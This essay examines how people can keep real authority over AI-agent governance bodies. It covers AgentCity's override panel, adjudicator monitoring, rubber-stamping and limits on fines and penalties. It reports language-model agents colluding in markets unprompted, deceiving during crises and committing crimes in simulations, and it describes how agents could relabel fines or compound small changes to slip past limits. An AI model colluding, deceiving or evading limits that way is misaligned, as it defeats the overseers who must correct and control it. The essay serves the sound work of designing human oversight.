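# Keeping final human authority over governance bodies run by AI agents

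## Agent-run governance bodies and what final human authority over them means

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps with little human help. It plans, calls software tools, spends money and writes to other agents. When many agents with different owners share a market or a pool of resources, they need common rules, and somebody has to settle disputes and deal with cheating. People can do that work, but some researchers now propose giving much of it to the agents themselves, and a few have built small simulated societies in which agents do it.

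The case for agent-run governance bodies rests partly on speed, since agents strike deals faster than a human committee can meet, and partly on worry about what ungoverned agents do in groups. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites market experiments in which language-model agents divided up the trade among themselves without being told to collude. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) cites a simulated economy in which 31.4% of agents turned to deception during crises. Both papers conclude that agents need institutions around them as well as good training. But an institution that can fine, suspend or exclude is itself powerful, and the people affected by its decisions will want to know who can overrule it.

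The term *agent body* here means an institution in which AI agents make rules, decide disputes or impose penalties that bind others. Any one of these functions is enough. Five agents that vote on which draft of a program to keep are not an agent body, because they are dividing up their own work and bind no one else. An agent that recommends a refund to a human manager doesn't qualify either, because it is only giving advice. Some cases are less clear. Blocking a payment is close to a penalty, so whether a fraud filter counts depends on whether an agent made the decision and whether the customer is bound by it.

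*Final human authority* means the power of identified people to block, reverse or end any decision of an agent body, with the information and time to use that power. The people must be identified because a power assigned to "the operator" or "the community" may turn out to belong to nobody when it is needed. Ensuring that they have the information and time is the difficult part, and most of the problems in this subject come from it.

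### What people have built and what they have proposed

The working examples are small and mostly games. Fortune (2026) reported on simulated worlds in which agents voted on proposals, with the language model varying between worlds. In the world that ran on Anthropic's Claude, agents cast 332 votes in favour of 58 proposals, an approval rate of 98%. Agents in the worlds that ran on Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast argued more, with agreement between 55% and 85%. Those worlds were also much more disorderly, and the Gemini agents committed 683 crimes in 15 days. Agents in the GPT-5-mini world committed only two crimes, but that world lasted just seven days because they neglected their own survival.

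The 98% figure makes it hard for a human overseer to know which laws to review. Close votes point a reviewer to doubtful laws, but a nearly unanimous legislature gives no such help. A reviewer cannot tell from the vote count whether the 58 proposals were good or whether no agent examined them. It is unclear how far this applies to real institutions, since the votes bound only other characters in the simulation.

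Researchers have also tested agents as voters in blockchain organisations. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers share, so that no single party can quietly alter it. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, keeps its rules and often its money on such a ledger and makes decisions by a vote of its members, whose votes usually carry more weight the more tokens they hold. Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025), in *DAO-AI*, built an AI voter and gave it more than 3,000 proposals from major blockchain protocols. The agent read each proposal and the record of earlier debate, then chose a position. Its choices agreed strongly with the human and token-weighted outcomes, but where most proposals pass, a voter who always says yes will also agree with most outcomes. The agent voted in a simulation, so its choices bound nobody. Even in a real DAO vote, an AI voter would be one member of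 a mostly human electorate rather than part of a body run by agents.

Much of the technical infrastructure for a society of agents already exists. *Governance by Design* (2026) matches the technical standards that agents use on the open internet to functions that a society needs. The x402 standard lets agents pay each other, the Model Context Protocol connects them to tools and data, and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol lets them find and message one another. These standards cover payment and communication well but norms poorly. Agents can present a card that states who they are, but no shared body of rules yet supports it. A population of agents exists too. Ruan cites a count of more than 770,000 agents registered on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, of which about 90,000 were active over a three-week period.

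The rest are designs on paper, and AgentCity is the most useful of them to an auditor because so much of it is documented.

### AgentCity, step by step

AgentCity is a 2026 research architecture for agents that have different owners and work on shared jobs. It is built on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that run automatically when their conditions are met. It divides power so that agents legislate, deterministic software executes their legislation, and humans adjudicate.

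The contracts come in three tiers. Foundational contracts set who may take part and what the whole system is for. Meta-contracts set the procedures each of the three branches follows. People write both, and agents cannot change either. Agents write only the operational contracts, which set out how to split a particular job into tasks, what skills each task needs, and each task's budget, deadline and quality standard. "Legislate" therefore overstates what agents do, because an operational contract is more like a detailed work order than a statute, although it binds every agent that takes part.

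An operational contract passes through six stages.

1. An agent proposes a way to split up the job and finds sponsors, normally at least five.
2. The agents deliberate. A regulator agent first publishes performance data, then the agents hold a straw poll, and then they speak in random order for up to three rounds.
3. The agents vote, and at least 60% of them must take part. Each has one vote and ranks every option. The winner is the option that beats the most rivals in head-to-head comparisons (Copeland's method).
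4. Software checks the winner against the human-written contracts. It tests the budget, whether agents with the required skills exist, whether the plan respects the separation of the branches, and whether the tasks fit together. A proposal that fails cannot take effect.
5. A codifier agent turns the approved proposal into a contract by filling in a standard template.
6. Software compares the finished contract with the approved proposal, item by item, and rejects any mismatch.

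No person is on that list. For jobs that the system classes as high-risk, a human adjudicator must also approve the code before it goes live, but an ordinary contract can be proposed and take effect without any human reading it. This can happen quickly, as the default time limits in the prototype's protocol are 10 minutes for a proposal, 15 for bids from agents that want the work, 5 for regulatory review and 5 for final approval.

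Agents then carry out the tasks while software monitors them. If an agent strays too far from its past behaviour or makes too many tool calls, the software freezes it and keeps a record for a human to examine. Every agent can be traced to a human or corporate owner who has put down a deposit. When an agent misbehaves, its owner bears the penalty, which may be losing part of the deposit or having the agent frozen.

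Humans exercise their authority through the override panel. Its members can freeze and unfreeze agents, order sanctions, end a job and amend the constitutional settings, such as how much deviation triggers a freeze. The designers put several restraints on the panel.

The minimum quorum is 2*f* + 1, where *f* is the number of corrupt adjudicators the system should survive. For *f* = 2, this is five, and the designers recommend seven. A rotation rule stops any adjudicator from being the sole approver of more than two decisions of the same type in a row. A conflict-of-interest rule bars adjudicators from ruling on a job if the blockchain record links them to an agent working on it, though they may still watch. This check on recorded addresses will miss a business partner or a second account under another name. Adjudicators also put down deposits, and two-thirds of the panel can vote to confiscate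 a colleague's. On the designers' figures for a job worth $100,000, an attacker would have to bribe five of seven adjudicators and cover about $71,000 in deposits, but at the prototype's deposit levels the same bribe comes to $62.50.

In AgentCity's table of settings, the quorum is the number of adjudicators who must be registered before a job may start, not the number who must agree to each act. Under the detailed protocol, one adjudicator's signature is enough to freeze an agent, end a job or change a constitutional setting, while lifting an emergency stop takes two. Elsewhere, however, AgentCity describes constitutional changes as a matter for majority vote. It is also inconsistent about overrides. According to one table, outsiders cannot override contracts once agents have deployed them, but the panel's protocol lets an adjudicator amend a task's terms after a freeze or abort the job.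 Anyone relying on AgentCity for final human authority would need to settle both points in the code.

Software also monitors the adjudicators. It flags any panel member who approves more than 95% of items, or more than 20 in a row, and repeated alerts freeze the whole system until every unflagged member signs a release. The aim is sensible, but an honest adjudicator who sees mostly sound work will trigger the same alerts as a lazy one, and the designers admit that false alarms rise steeply if more than 90% of the work is actually sound.

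### What the AgentCity experiment can and cannot establish

The designers registered their hypotheses in advance. The main experiment puts 200 agents through 200 rounds of shared production under four arrangements, ranging from no governance to the full system, and repeats each arrangement ten times. Halfway through, the experimenters add 15 hostile agents, five of which vote as a bloc, and remove 20 of the most reputable agents. A second experiment varies the population from 50 to 1,000. When the designers described this work in 2026, the experiments were still running and the tables of results were marked "pending". They had only a set of small pilots at that point and promised the full results in a later revision.

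Even a complete set of results would not show how well human adjudicators perform, because the experiment has none. Instead, a program applies fixed decision rules that the designers tuned on 30 labelled scenarios. Because the program doesn't tire, fall behind or decide inconsistently, the designers treat its success rate as an upper bound on what people would achieve. One of the registered predictions is that the override panel will act within two legislative rounds of an alert about a voting bloc. Since a program acts as the panel, success would show that the alert reached the right place, but not how a person would handle the fortieth alert of the afternoon. The designers plan a small comparison in which three people judge 50 alerts.

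The design makes two further assumptions that affect human control. It treats the four kinds of clerk agent that run the legislature, including the regulator and the codifier, as trustworthy, and largely leaves the case of a corrupted clerk to future work. It also assumes that enough adjudicators act in good faith. The designers acknowledge that no defence is left if the panel fails and most of the working agents are hostile.

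### Two neighbouring designs

Ruan's working paper applies the same three branches to a whole economy of agent-run enterprises. Independent verification comes before any result is released or any irreversible action is taken, and contested matters are escalated to what Ruan calls a Judicial DAO. Checking before an irreversible step is better than repairing the damage afterwards. But a DAO decides by the votes of its members, so final human authority depends on who those members are. A committee of named people could hold that authority, but a pool of token-holders, some of them perhaps agents, could not, at least on the definition above. Ruan concedes that more theory is needed on when the parties would accept such rulings as legitimate. The supporting case study works through a design for cross-border financial settlement rather than reporting a trial.

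Pierucci and colleagues concentrate on enforcement. They propose a *governance graph*, a public map of the standings an agent can have (in good order, admonished, fined, suspended) and the events that move it from one to another. A public, machine-readable manifest states the rules. One component, the Oracle, checks agents' logged actions and messages against the manifest, and another, the Controller, applies the penalty. The approach draws on an idea from economics that if the penalty for breaking a rule is larger than the most any agent could gain by breaking it, an agent does better by obeying, whatever its private goals. This simple version assumes that every breach is detected. If the Oracle catches only one in four, the penalty has to be more than four times the gain.

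Human regulators in this scheme follow events through dashboards that summarise sanctions and violations across the whole population of agents. AgentCity's panel would need something similar to know what its agents are doing. The dashboards provide the information that final human authority requires, but a power to reverse decisions would have to be added. The governance graph is also a theoretical proposal, although a companion paper applies it to pricing agents that learn to collude.

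### Formal authority and real authority

All three designs give people a place at or near the top, but those people might not actually decide anything. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A company's board has the formal authority to reject a merger, but if only the chief executive understands the merger, the chief executive has the real authority.

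In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is any good. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. An informed superior picks the project she likes best, but an uninformed one accepts an informed subordinate's recommendation because that is better than choosing blind. The subordinate therefore gets its way with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If human reviewers understand one decision in ten and the agents understand nine in ten, the agents have real authority over 81% of decisions, even though the humans keep the formal right to refuse every one.

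Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift real authority to subordinates, and an agent body produces a lot of both. Their model fits agent bodies less well in its account of why an uninformed superior accepts a recommendation. The superior accepts it because the two parties' interests overlap enough to make that a decent bet, but with an agent body, that overlap is what the overseer is supposed to be checking.

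AgentCity's estimates suggest how far a human's formal authority could exceed their ability to check what agents do. In its example, a job uses 50 software services, each with three links to others, for a total of 150 links. At five minutes a link, one auditor would need 12.5 hours to inspect them all, which is longer than most such jobs take to run. AgentCity also estimates that a human reviewer with a computing degree and ten hours' training would catch a deliberately hidden flaw in a contract's code only 30% to 50% of the time. These figures are the designers' guesses, not measurements. If they are roughly right, the adjudicator who signs off a high-risk contract has full formal authority over it but would miss deliberate sabotage at least half the time.

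*Nominal authority* is power that exists on paper but does not change outcomes. *Rubber-stamping* is approval without the scrutiny that could have led to refusal. Real authority is usually lost through rubber-stamping, as people stop being in a position to use a human veto that no one has repealed.

### When each control acts

The tools for keeping human authority effective differ mostly in when they apply, and their drawbacks depend on that timing. Some apply before the body decides anything. People can reserve certain kinds of decisions (reserved matters), as AgentCity does with its upper two tiers of contracts, or grant the body its powers only until a set date. These controls require little attention per decision, but whoever writes them has to foresee the problems.

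Other powers apply while a decision is pending. Under ratification, a rule has no effect until people approve it, while under a veto it takes effect unless they reject it. A timelock, an enforced delay between adoption and execution, gives people time to review a decision. During that delay a guardian may pause or cancel the decision but cannot replace it with a different one. This stage is the best time to prevent harm, but it is also the hardest to staff because reviewers have to keep up with the pace at which the body makes decisions.

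The rest act afterwards. Affected parties can complain or appeal, overseers can audit a sample of decisions, and a rule can lapse on its expiry date unless somebody renews it. An emergency stop can halt a pending decision or one already in force. Later review has the advantage that reviewers can see a decision's effects, but it works only for effects that somebody can undo. For example, a seller can still receive a wrongly withheld payment with interest, but nobody can make a leaked customer list private again.

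### The marketplace example

The example used to test each control is an invented online marketplace where software agents buy and sell services for their owners. An agent body governs the marketplace and performs all three functions. It writes the rules on listings, refunds and conduct, decides disputes between buyers and sellers, and fines or suspends those who break the rules.

In this example, whose figures are all made up, a governance body run by AI agents adopts 200 rules a week for a marketplace and decides 5,000 disputes a day, or 35,000 a week. The company that owns the marketplace employs ten human reviewers, who together provide 300 hours of careful review a week. A reviewer needs 45 minutes to review a rule properly and 20 minutes for a dispute. These times are meant to be ordinary, long enough to read the rule or decision and think of a reason to reject it.

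The ten reviewers have formal authority to overturn anything the body does. Reading every new rule would take them 150 hours, half their combined time for the week. Even if they spent the other 150 hours entirely on disputes, leaving no time for anything else, they would get through only 450 of the 35,000.

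## Setting limits on what an agent body may decide

Ten reviewers who can read 450 out of 35,000 disputes need a way to make sure the most serious decisions reach them. The simplest way is to list reserved matters, which only people may decide.

### Drawing up the list

A sensible start is to list every kind of decision the body could take, including ones nobody expects it to take, and to imagine a bad version of each. Five tests then help identify which decisions to reserve for humans, and meeting any one of them is enough reason to reserve a decision.

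The most obvious test is whether anyone could undo the decision, and the answer can change with time. A suspension is easy to lift, but a small seller with no income for six weeks may already have closed. The drafters should therefore ask whether people could still put things right by the time they are likely to notice. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes that the people affected by an AI agent decide, through a kind of weighted vote, how much computing power it gets. It excludes catastrophic and irreversible harm from this scheme and relies on a fixed safety ceiling instead. If a vote of the affected people is the wrong way to make decisions about such harm, a vote of agents is surely worse.

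Another test is whether the decision affects people who never agreed to the body's authority. Sellers accept the marketplace's terms when they join, but the people whose personal data they hold do not. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) gives the example of an office block where agents for the electricity grid, the building's operator and the tenants bargain over the air conditioning. The tenants' agent may relax the agreed range of 21 to 26°C by one degree in return for payment. No bargain may take an occupied room above 28°C, because that limit protects occupants who have no part in the bargaining, some of whom tolerate heat badly. Changing the limit requires notice, the consent of every class of party and a human signature.

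The size of the loss also matters, and a fixed sum measures it poorly. A $5,000 penalty may be a nuisance to one seller but ruin another, so a limit can refer to a share of the seller's monthly sales as well as to an amount. Penalties on humans need a separate limit, because an agent's owner pays its fines and nearly every penalty eventually affects a person. One reasonable rule is that the body may freeze a misbehaving agent, but only people may bar its owner.

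The most important limit is on decisions that change the body's own powers or the controls that people hold over it, because every other limit depends on this one. Some of these changes are easy to spot, such as doubling the maximum fine, but others look routine, such as shortening the reviewers' deadline or changing the format of the logs they read. Ghoroghi wants the rules and the software that enforces them kept under version control, with a record of every change, since protecting a rule is pointless if somebody can silently alter the program that applies it. In the scheme that Chandra and colleagues propose, the governed agent has no vote. If the vote succeeds, the agent receives either the amount that the voters' support would earn it or the safety ceiling, whichever is smaller, and more support cannot raise the ceiling.

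A list of reserved decisions can pass every test and still be too long for the reviewers to handle. If the marketplace reserved one dispute in a hundred, the reviewers would have 350 to decide each week, which would take about 117 of their 300 hours. Reserving one in twenty would take 583 hours, nearly twice what they have.

### Three ways to write a limit

People can list the subjects the body may decide and keep the rest for themselves, or they can list the subjects it may not decide and leave it the rest. The two lists may divide the existing work identically, but they treat new subjects differently. Suppose the agents propose lending money to sellers who are waiting for payment, and nobody had thought about lending. The proposal goes to people if the list names permitted subjects, but the body may go ahead if the list names forbidden ones. This difference matters more for a body that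 adopts 200 rules a week, because it will often take up subjects nobody had considered.

With a permitted list, people must also deal with every harmless new matter that the list doesn't cover. They will be tempted to add a broad entry such as "matters incidental to trade", which can be read so widely that the list no longer limits what the agent body may decide.

Numerical caps are the easiest limits to enforce, but they restrict only quantities. A $500 cap on fines doesn't restrict a decision to close an account, which may involve no money. Combining caps with a permitted list and a short forbidden list will usually work better than using any of them alone. The permitted list sets the subjects the body may decide, the caps limit the amounts, and the forbidden list overrides both, so the body can't approve a change to the human controls as, say, a "listing standard".

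### What software can check

Chandra and colleagues separate facts that hardware can attest from judgements that it cannot. A chip can produce evidence of which model ran, how much computing it used and whether it kept to approved tools. Deciding whether the result harmed anyone requires an audit or something like a court, and they allow people to challenge and appeal that finding.

Even a measurable limit can involve guesswork when software has to apply it in advance. In Ghoroghi's example, a request arrives from the grid at 13:20 to cut demand that afternoon, and the operator's agent proposes to let the building warm up. The checking software predicts 27.5°C on the top floor, with a margin of error of one degree. Since the true figure could be 28.5°C, which is above the limit, the software blocks the command. The agent then proposes a gentler plan, with a predicted temperature of 26.9°C,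 or 27.9°C at worst, and the software allows it 47 seconds after the original request. The numbers are illustrative, and Ghoroghi notes that real margins are often wider. With a margin of 1.5 degrees, the gentler plan would have failed too. The software does not block commands over carbon emissions, because each event adds little and the forecasts are poor. Instead, it keeps a running total and later reconciles it with meter readings.

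A marketplace has no thermometer, and most of its limits mix something countable with something that people have to interpret.

| Limit | What software can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| No fine above $500 | The amount of each payment | Whether a withheld refund is really a fine |
| No permanent bans on people | Whether an account stays closed for more than 30 days | Whether repeated short suspensions amount to a ban |
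| No rules that bind outsiders | Whether a rule names anyone who is not a member | Whether a rule for members shifts costs onto others |
| No changes to human controls | Whether a rule edits protected settings | Whether a new log format makes review harder |

Drafters can shrink the right-hand column by choosing a wider limit that is easier to check, for example by sending a person every change to the logs, but this causes more false alarms.

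### Who decides what falls within the limits

Somebody has to decide whether a matter falls within the agent body's limits when those limits are unclear, and the body will usually face the question first. Arbitration has long had the same problem. Arbitrators are private judges whose power comes from the parties' agreement, so a party who dislikes how a case is going can object that the agreement never covered the dispute. If every such objection went straight to court, either party could stall an arbitration by making one.

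Arbitration usually deals with disputes over a tribunal's authority through *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*. UNCITRAL (2006), the United Nations trade law commission that wrote a model arbitration statute for countries to adopt, explains this as the tribunal's power to rule on its own jurisdiction without first going to a court. In England, Part I of the Arbitration Act 1996, *Arbitration pursuant to an arbitration agreement*, divides jurisdiction into whether a valid agreement exists, whether the tribunal is properly constituted, and what matters the parties submitted to it. An agent body would face similar questions about whether the seller agreed to its authority, whether the right agents, running the approved models, are sitting on the case, and whether people handed over this kind of dispute.

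A court can review the tribunal's ruling on its own jurisdiction. Under the model law, as published by the Organization of American States, a party must object as soon as a matter that may be outside that jurisdiction comes up. If the tribunal rules at once that it has jurisdiction, either party has 30 days to ask a court to decide, and nobody can appeal the court's decision. The tribunal may continue while the court decides. UNCITRAL describes the short deadline, the lack of appeal and the freedom to continue as safeguards against delaying tactics. The tribunal may instead leave the question for its final award, in which case a court can examine it when a party challenges the award or resists enforcement.

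An agent body needs the same division, with the final ruling made outside it. If the agents had the final word on what counts as a penalty, a limit on penalties would restrain them only when they agreed that it applied. A second panel of agents would not solve this, because it might run on the same models and repeat the same misreading, and someone would still have to rule on the limits of its powers. The final ruling must therefore come from people whose authority does not come from the body.

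Two parts of the arbitration model transfer badly to agent bodies. In the 30 days a party has to go to court, the marketplace body would decide 150,000 disputes, perhaps thousands of them on the contested reading. It can keep deciding refunds during that time, but if a class of decisions is hard to undo, the whole class should wait until the reading is settled. Arbitration also relies on an opponent with a reason to object. In an agent body, both sides' agents may accept a decision that harms an outsider who has never heard of the case. People therefore need the power to call in any matter themselves, and the body needs a duty to refer doubtful ones, although it can only refer those where it notices the doubt. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) imposes such a duty on the private company that administers its telephone subsidies, which must ask the Commission whenever the rules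 are unclear or don't address an issue.

### How little a vague limit restrains

The same subsidy programme led to the latest major US ruling on how precise a grant of power must be. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give away its power to legislate, but it may leave discretion to an agency if it supplies an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy to pursue and boundaries to stay within. The *Harvard Law Review* comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) calls the doctrine "remarkably lax". The Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes under it, both in 1935. One let the president ban oil shipments without any criterion, and the other let the president approve codes of conduct for all American trade and industry. The Court has upheld instructions to regulate in the "public interest" and to set "just and reasonable" rates.

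In *Federal Communications Commission et al. v. Consumers' Research et al.* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold the charges that telephone companies pay to fund service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Congress had set no maximum rate, telling the FCC only to collect a "sufficient" amount, and the rate had reached 25.2% in early 2022. Justice Kagan reasoned that "sufficient" sets a maximum as well as a minimum, because collecting far more than the program needs would also violate the instruction. The word worked as a limit because Congress had also specified who could benefit and required the funded services to be widely used, affordable and essential. The challengers wanted a numerical cap, but Kagan replied that even a cap of $5 trillion would satisfy them, though it would be too high to limit the FCC.

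A charter that told agents to act "in the interests of the marketplace" would be about as loose as "public interest" is in American law. "Public interest" is tolerable there because judges read it in light of the rest of the statute and can hear challenges to how an agency applies it. The agents would have only the charter's phrase to go on, and a language model can write a plausible argument that almost any rule serves the marketplace. The drafters would do better to specify who and what in detail, as the subsidy law does.

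The nondelegation doctrine is lax partly because judges defer to an elected Congress, and a company has no reason to give its own software the same latitude. It could instead adapt the stricter major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it settles an issue of vast economic or political importance. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, suggests that the Court has lost interest in reviving nondelegation because this and other reforms now address the same concern. Under a similar rule for agent bodies, vague wording would not authorise a body to decide a high-stakes matter.

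The subsidy case also shows that lawful delegation does not guarantee real control. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the private administrator's figures. The U.S. Supreme Court held it sufficient that the figures could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". Because this is a test of formal authority, an agent body could pass it even if its human overseers approved everything without reading it.

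### How limits erode

A body can get around a limit without breaking it by relabelling what it does. In the subsidy case, the challengers tried to confine their demand for a numerical limit to taxes, which would have exempted the many charges they called fees. The majority called the distinction a "morass". Banks pay for deposit insurance and benefit from it, but so do depositors and the wider public, so the charge could be seen as a tax or a fee. In the marketplace, a body that may not fine anyone more than $500 could adopt a $2,000 "relisting fee" for sellers who deliver late. The remedy is to define a fine by its effect, for instance as any money taken from a seller's balance that does not pay for a service the seller chose to buy.

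Agents can also make a large change through a series of small ones. If they may raise the maximum fine by 10% at a time, eight raises will more than double it. A fixed ceiling, like the 28°C limit in Ghoroghi's building, prevents this however many steps the agents take.

Separate decisions can add up in the same way, even if no agent planned it. Suppose the company reserves for humans any penalty that takes more than $1,000 from one seller, and its programmers implement this as a cap of $500 per fine. A seller's warehouse floods, and 60 parcels go out late in one week. The body fines the seller $400 for each. Every fine passes the check, so the seller loses $24,000 without a person reviewing the case.

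Now suppose the software totals each seller's fines over the past 30 days and holds any fine that would take the total above $1,000. The first two fines bring the total to $800. The third would bring it to $1,200, so the software holds it and sends the case to a reviewer, who sees the 60 late parcels as one event and can ask what happened. The seller has lost $800, and the review has taken the company perhaps 20 minutes.

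The cumulative cap holds only if the programmers get some details right. The software has to check the total and add the new fine in a single step. Otherwise, 60 agents that read a total of zero at the same moment would all issue fines. It should total the fines by owner, since one person may have several accounts, and use a moving window, since a total that resets on the first of the month allows $800 on the 31st and $800 the next day. Even then, two fines totaling $800 every 30 days would take about $10,000 a year from one seller, and $800 from each of 10,000 sellers is $8 million. The company would also want a yearly cap and a cap for the whole marketplace.

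Chandra and colleagues put a similar meter into hardware. Their agent runs under a signed licence that sets a computing budget, and the chip stops when the budget runs out or the licence expires. This limit is hard to evade, but it measures only computation, and closing a seller's account may take no more computation than approving a refund. They also point out that whoever holds the key that signs the licences is the real governing authority. In the marketplace, that would be whoever can reset the totals.

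### What the law already reserves

European law restricts some automated decisions regardless of what a charter says. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes it as a general ban on exclusively automated decisions, with exceptions such as contractual necessity and explicit consent. A marketplace would probably rely on the contractual exception for decisions about its sellers. Even then, a person may demand human intervention and contest the decision, so the company would need staff to respond. Sellers that are companies don't have this protection, because the GDPR protects only natural persons.

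The European Commission has proposed loosening the ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change would abandon the current structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions, which works like a list of permitted subjects. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that, by March 2026, a draft compromise among the member states appeared to have dropped the change.

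Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding an output or stopping the system. It does not reserve any particular decision for people, because a system can comply even if they leave most of its outputs alone. The high-risk category includes systems that help judges apply the law to facts, and the European Commission gives software that drafts judgments as an example. It also includes similar systems used in alternative dispute resolution (settling disputes outside the courts) when the outcome has legal effects for the parties. Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". That sentence is about judges, and a preamble guides interpretation without creating duties. If it also applies to private dispute resolution,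 a body that decides 5,000 disputes a day with no person involved would be hard to reconcile with it.

The scope of this category is disputed. Draft Commission guidelines of 19 May 2026 include arbitration in it, according to Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026). In a July letter published by the SCC Arbitration Institute (2026), a group of arbitration institutions raised concerns about how the guidelines treat institutions like theirs. It is at least as uncertain whether a marketplace's in-house dispute service belongs in the category.

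None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include dispute resolution, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in service by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private agent body that opens before December 2027 could therefore operate for years without a legal duty under Article 14. It is unclear whether a body that adopts 200 rules a week would count as changing its own design.

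## Approving and vetoing the rules that agents make

An agent body can stay within its permitted subjects and still make bad rules about them. The marketplace's agents are allowed to decide how long a seller has to contest a refund, and they could set the limit at only three hours. The company therefore needs a way to stop individual rules. Because 200 rules arrive each week, the most important feature of any procedure is what happens to a rule that nobody reads.

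### When the humans do nothing

Under ratification, a rule takes effect only if people approve it, while under a veto it takes effect unless they reject it. If reviewers read everything carefully, the two procedures give the same result, because reviewers would approve the same rules they would otherwise have let stand. The results differ when reviewers are ill, busy or unsure. If all ten of the marketplace's reviewers were away for a week, no new rules would take effect under ratification, but 200 rules that no person had seen would take effect under a veto.

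Ratification is less safe than this makes it look, because delaying a rule can also do harm. A rule that closes a loophole fraudsters are using would wait in the same queue as a rule about the size of photographs. As the queue grows, managers will press the reviewers to clear it, and the quickest way is to approve rules unread. The result is the same as with an unused veto, except that the company's records show a human approval for every rule, which is arguably worse.

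British law combines ratification and veto in several ways. Parliament often passes an Act in outline and lets ministers fill in the detail through regulations called statutory instruments. *The Legislative Process*, a 2018 report by the House of Lords Constitution Committee, explains the main ways Parliament can then control those instruments. These include the affirmative procedure, which is a form of ratification, and the negative procedure, which is a form of veto.

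| Procedure | When the rule takes effect | If Parliament does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | After both Houses approve a draft | It never takes effect |
| Made affirmative | Before Parliament approves it, often at once | It lapses after a set period |
| Draft negative | After a waiting period | It takes effect |
| Made negative | On the date the minister chooses | It stays in force |

The made affirmative procedure would suit a rule that closes the fraud loophole, because the rule could take effect immediately and would lapse if the reviewers never considered it. The procedure would be a poor choice for a rule that does lasting damage in its first week.

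Some Acts require approval only the first time a minister uses a power, with a veto for later uses. The committee disliked this because later uses can make larger changes than the first. An agent body could exploit the same gap by starting with a modest rule on a new subject.

### How often legislatures say no

Parliament almost never rejects an instrument under any of these procedures. Mitchell, in *The dangers of delegated legislation*, cites a 2016 lecture in which Lord Judge, a former Lord Chief Justice, said that one House or the other had rejected 17 of 170,000 instruments since 1950, or one in 10,000. The House of Commons last rejected one in 1979. An earlier count by the Hansard Society, which researches Parliament, found 16 rejections, 11 by the Commons and five by the Lords. The additional rejection in Lord Judge's count is probably the Lords' 2015 vote on cuts to tax credits, which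 formally only delayed the regulations, though the government then abandoned them.

The rejection rate of one in 10,000 slightly overstates Parliament's passivity, because many instruments never come before it. In the years up to 2015, ministers usually made 3,000 to 3,500 instruments a year, and around 1,200 were subject to parliamentary scrutiny. If that share held throughout, Parliament had a say over roughly 63,000 instruments and rejected about one in 3,700.

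Debates are a better sign of scrutiny than rejections. An MP who objects to a negative instrument can table a motion to annul it, but the government controls the Commons timetable and decides whether the motion is debated. Fox and Fowler (2021), in *End-of-session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process*, counted more than 800 made negative instruments in the 2019–21 session. MPs tabled motions against 13 and debated eight, only three of them within the 40-day review period. It is unclear whether a vote after that period would oblige the government to revoke an instrument.

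Rules can go undebated in the Commons even when MPs are interested in them. *Why MPs need our proposals to reform the delegated legislation system* (Fowler, 2023) describes two instruments whose review periods ran out in March 2023 without a Commons debate. One imposed controls on trade between Great Britain and Northern Ireland. The other blocked a Scottish bill on gender recognition, and 52 MPs from five parties had signed the motion against that instrument. The Lords, where the government has less control of the timetable, debated the trade instrument for almost two hours.

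The European Union relies on a veto as well. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a law can let the European Commission adopt delegated acts, which supplement or amend the law's non-essential parts. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, usually have two months to object and can extend that period. Either can block an act alone, and a law may also let either revoke the delegation. Parliament needs a majority of all its members, 361 of 720, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against the objection or revocation.

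The Commission has adopted well over 1,000 delegated acts since this system began in 2009, and Parliament and the Council have rarely objected. But in 2016 Parliament voted 602 to 4 against the detailed rules for an information sheet for retail investors, and in 2019 all 28 governments in the Council rejected a list of 23 places with weak controls on money laundering. The EU's system shows that a veto by one institution can work even when it is seldom used.

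### Whose agreement a veto needs

In the United States, the number of vetoes has depended heavily on who has to agree to them. From the 1930s, Congress often gave the executive a power but kept a *legislative veto*, a right to cancel particular uses of that power without passing a new law. Often a single house could do this. When the Supreme Court decided *INS v. Chadha* in 1983, nearly 200 statutes contained a legislative veto.

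Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge suspended his deportation because it would cause extreme hardship. The law allowed either house of Congress to veto such a suspension. In December 1975, after a committee had looked at 340 cases, the House of Representatives vetoed the suspensions for Chadha and five others without a debate or a recorded vote. The Supreme Court struck down the veto by seven votes to two. It reasoned that the House had made law by changing the legal rights of people outside Congress, and that the Constitution requires both houses to pass a law and present it to the president.

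A company is free to ignore that requirement and let one reviewer cancel a rule. Justice Powell's separate opinion is more relevant to a company. Powell thought the House had acted as a court by deciding that one person did not qualify to stay, without giving that person a court's protections. For the same reason, the marketplace's reviewers shouldn't use a power to veto general rules as a quick way to reverse the decision in one seller's case without hearing both sides.

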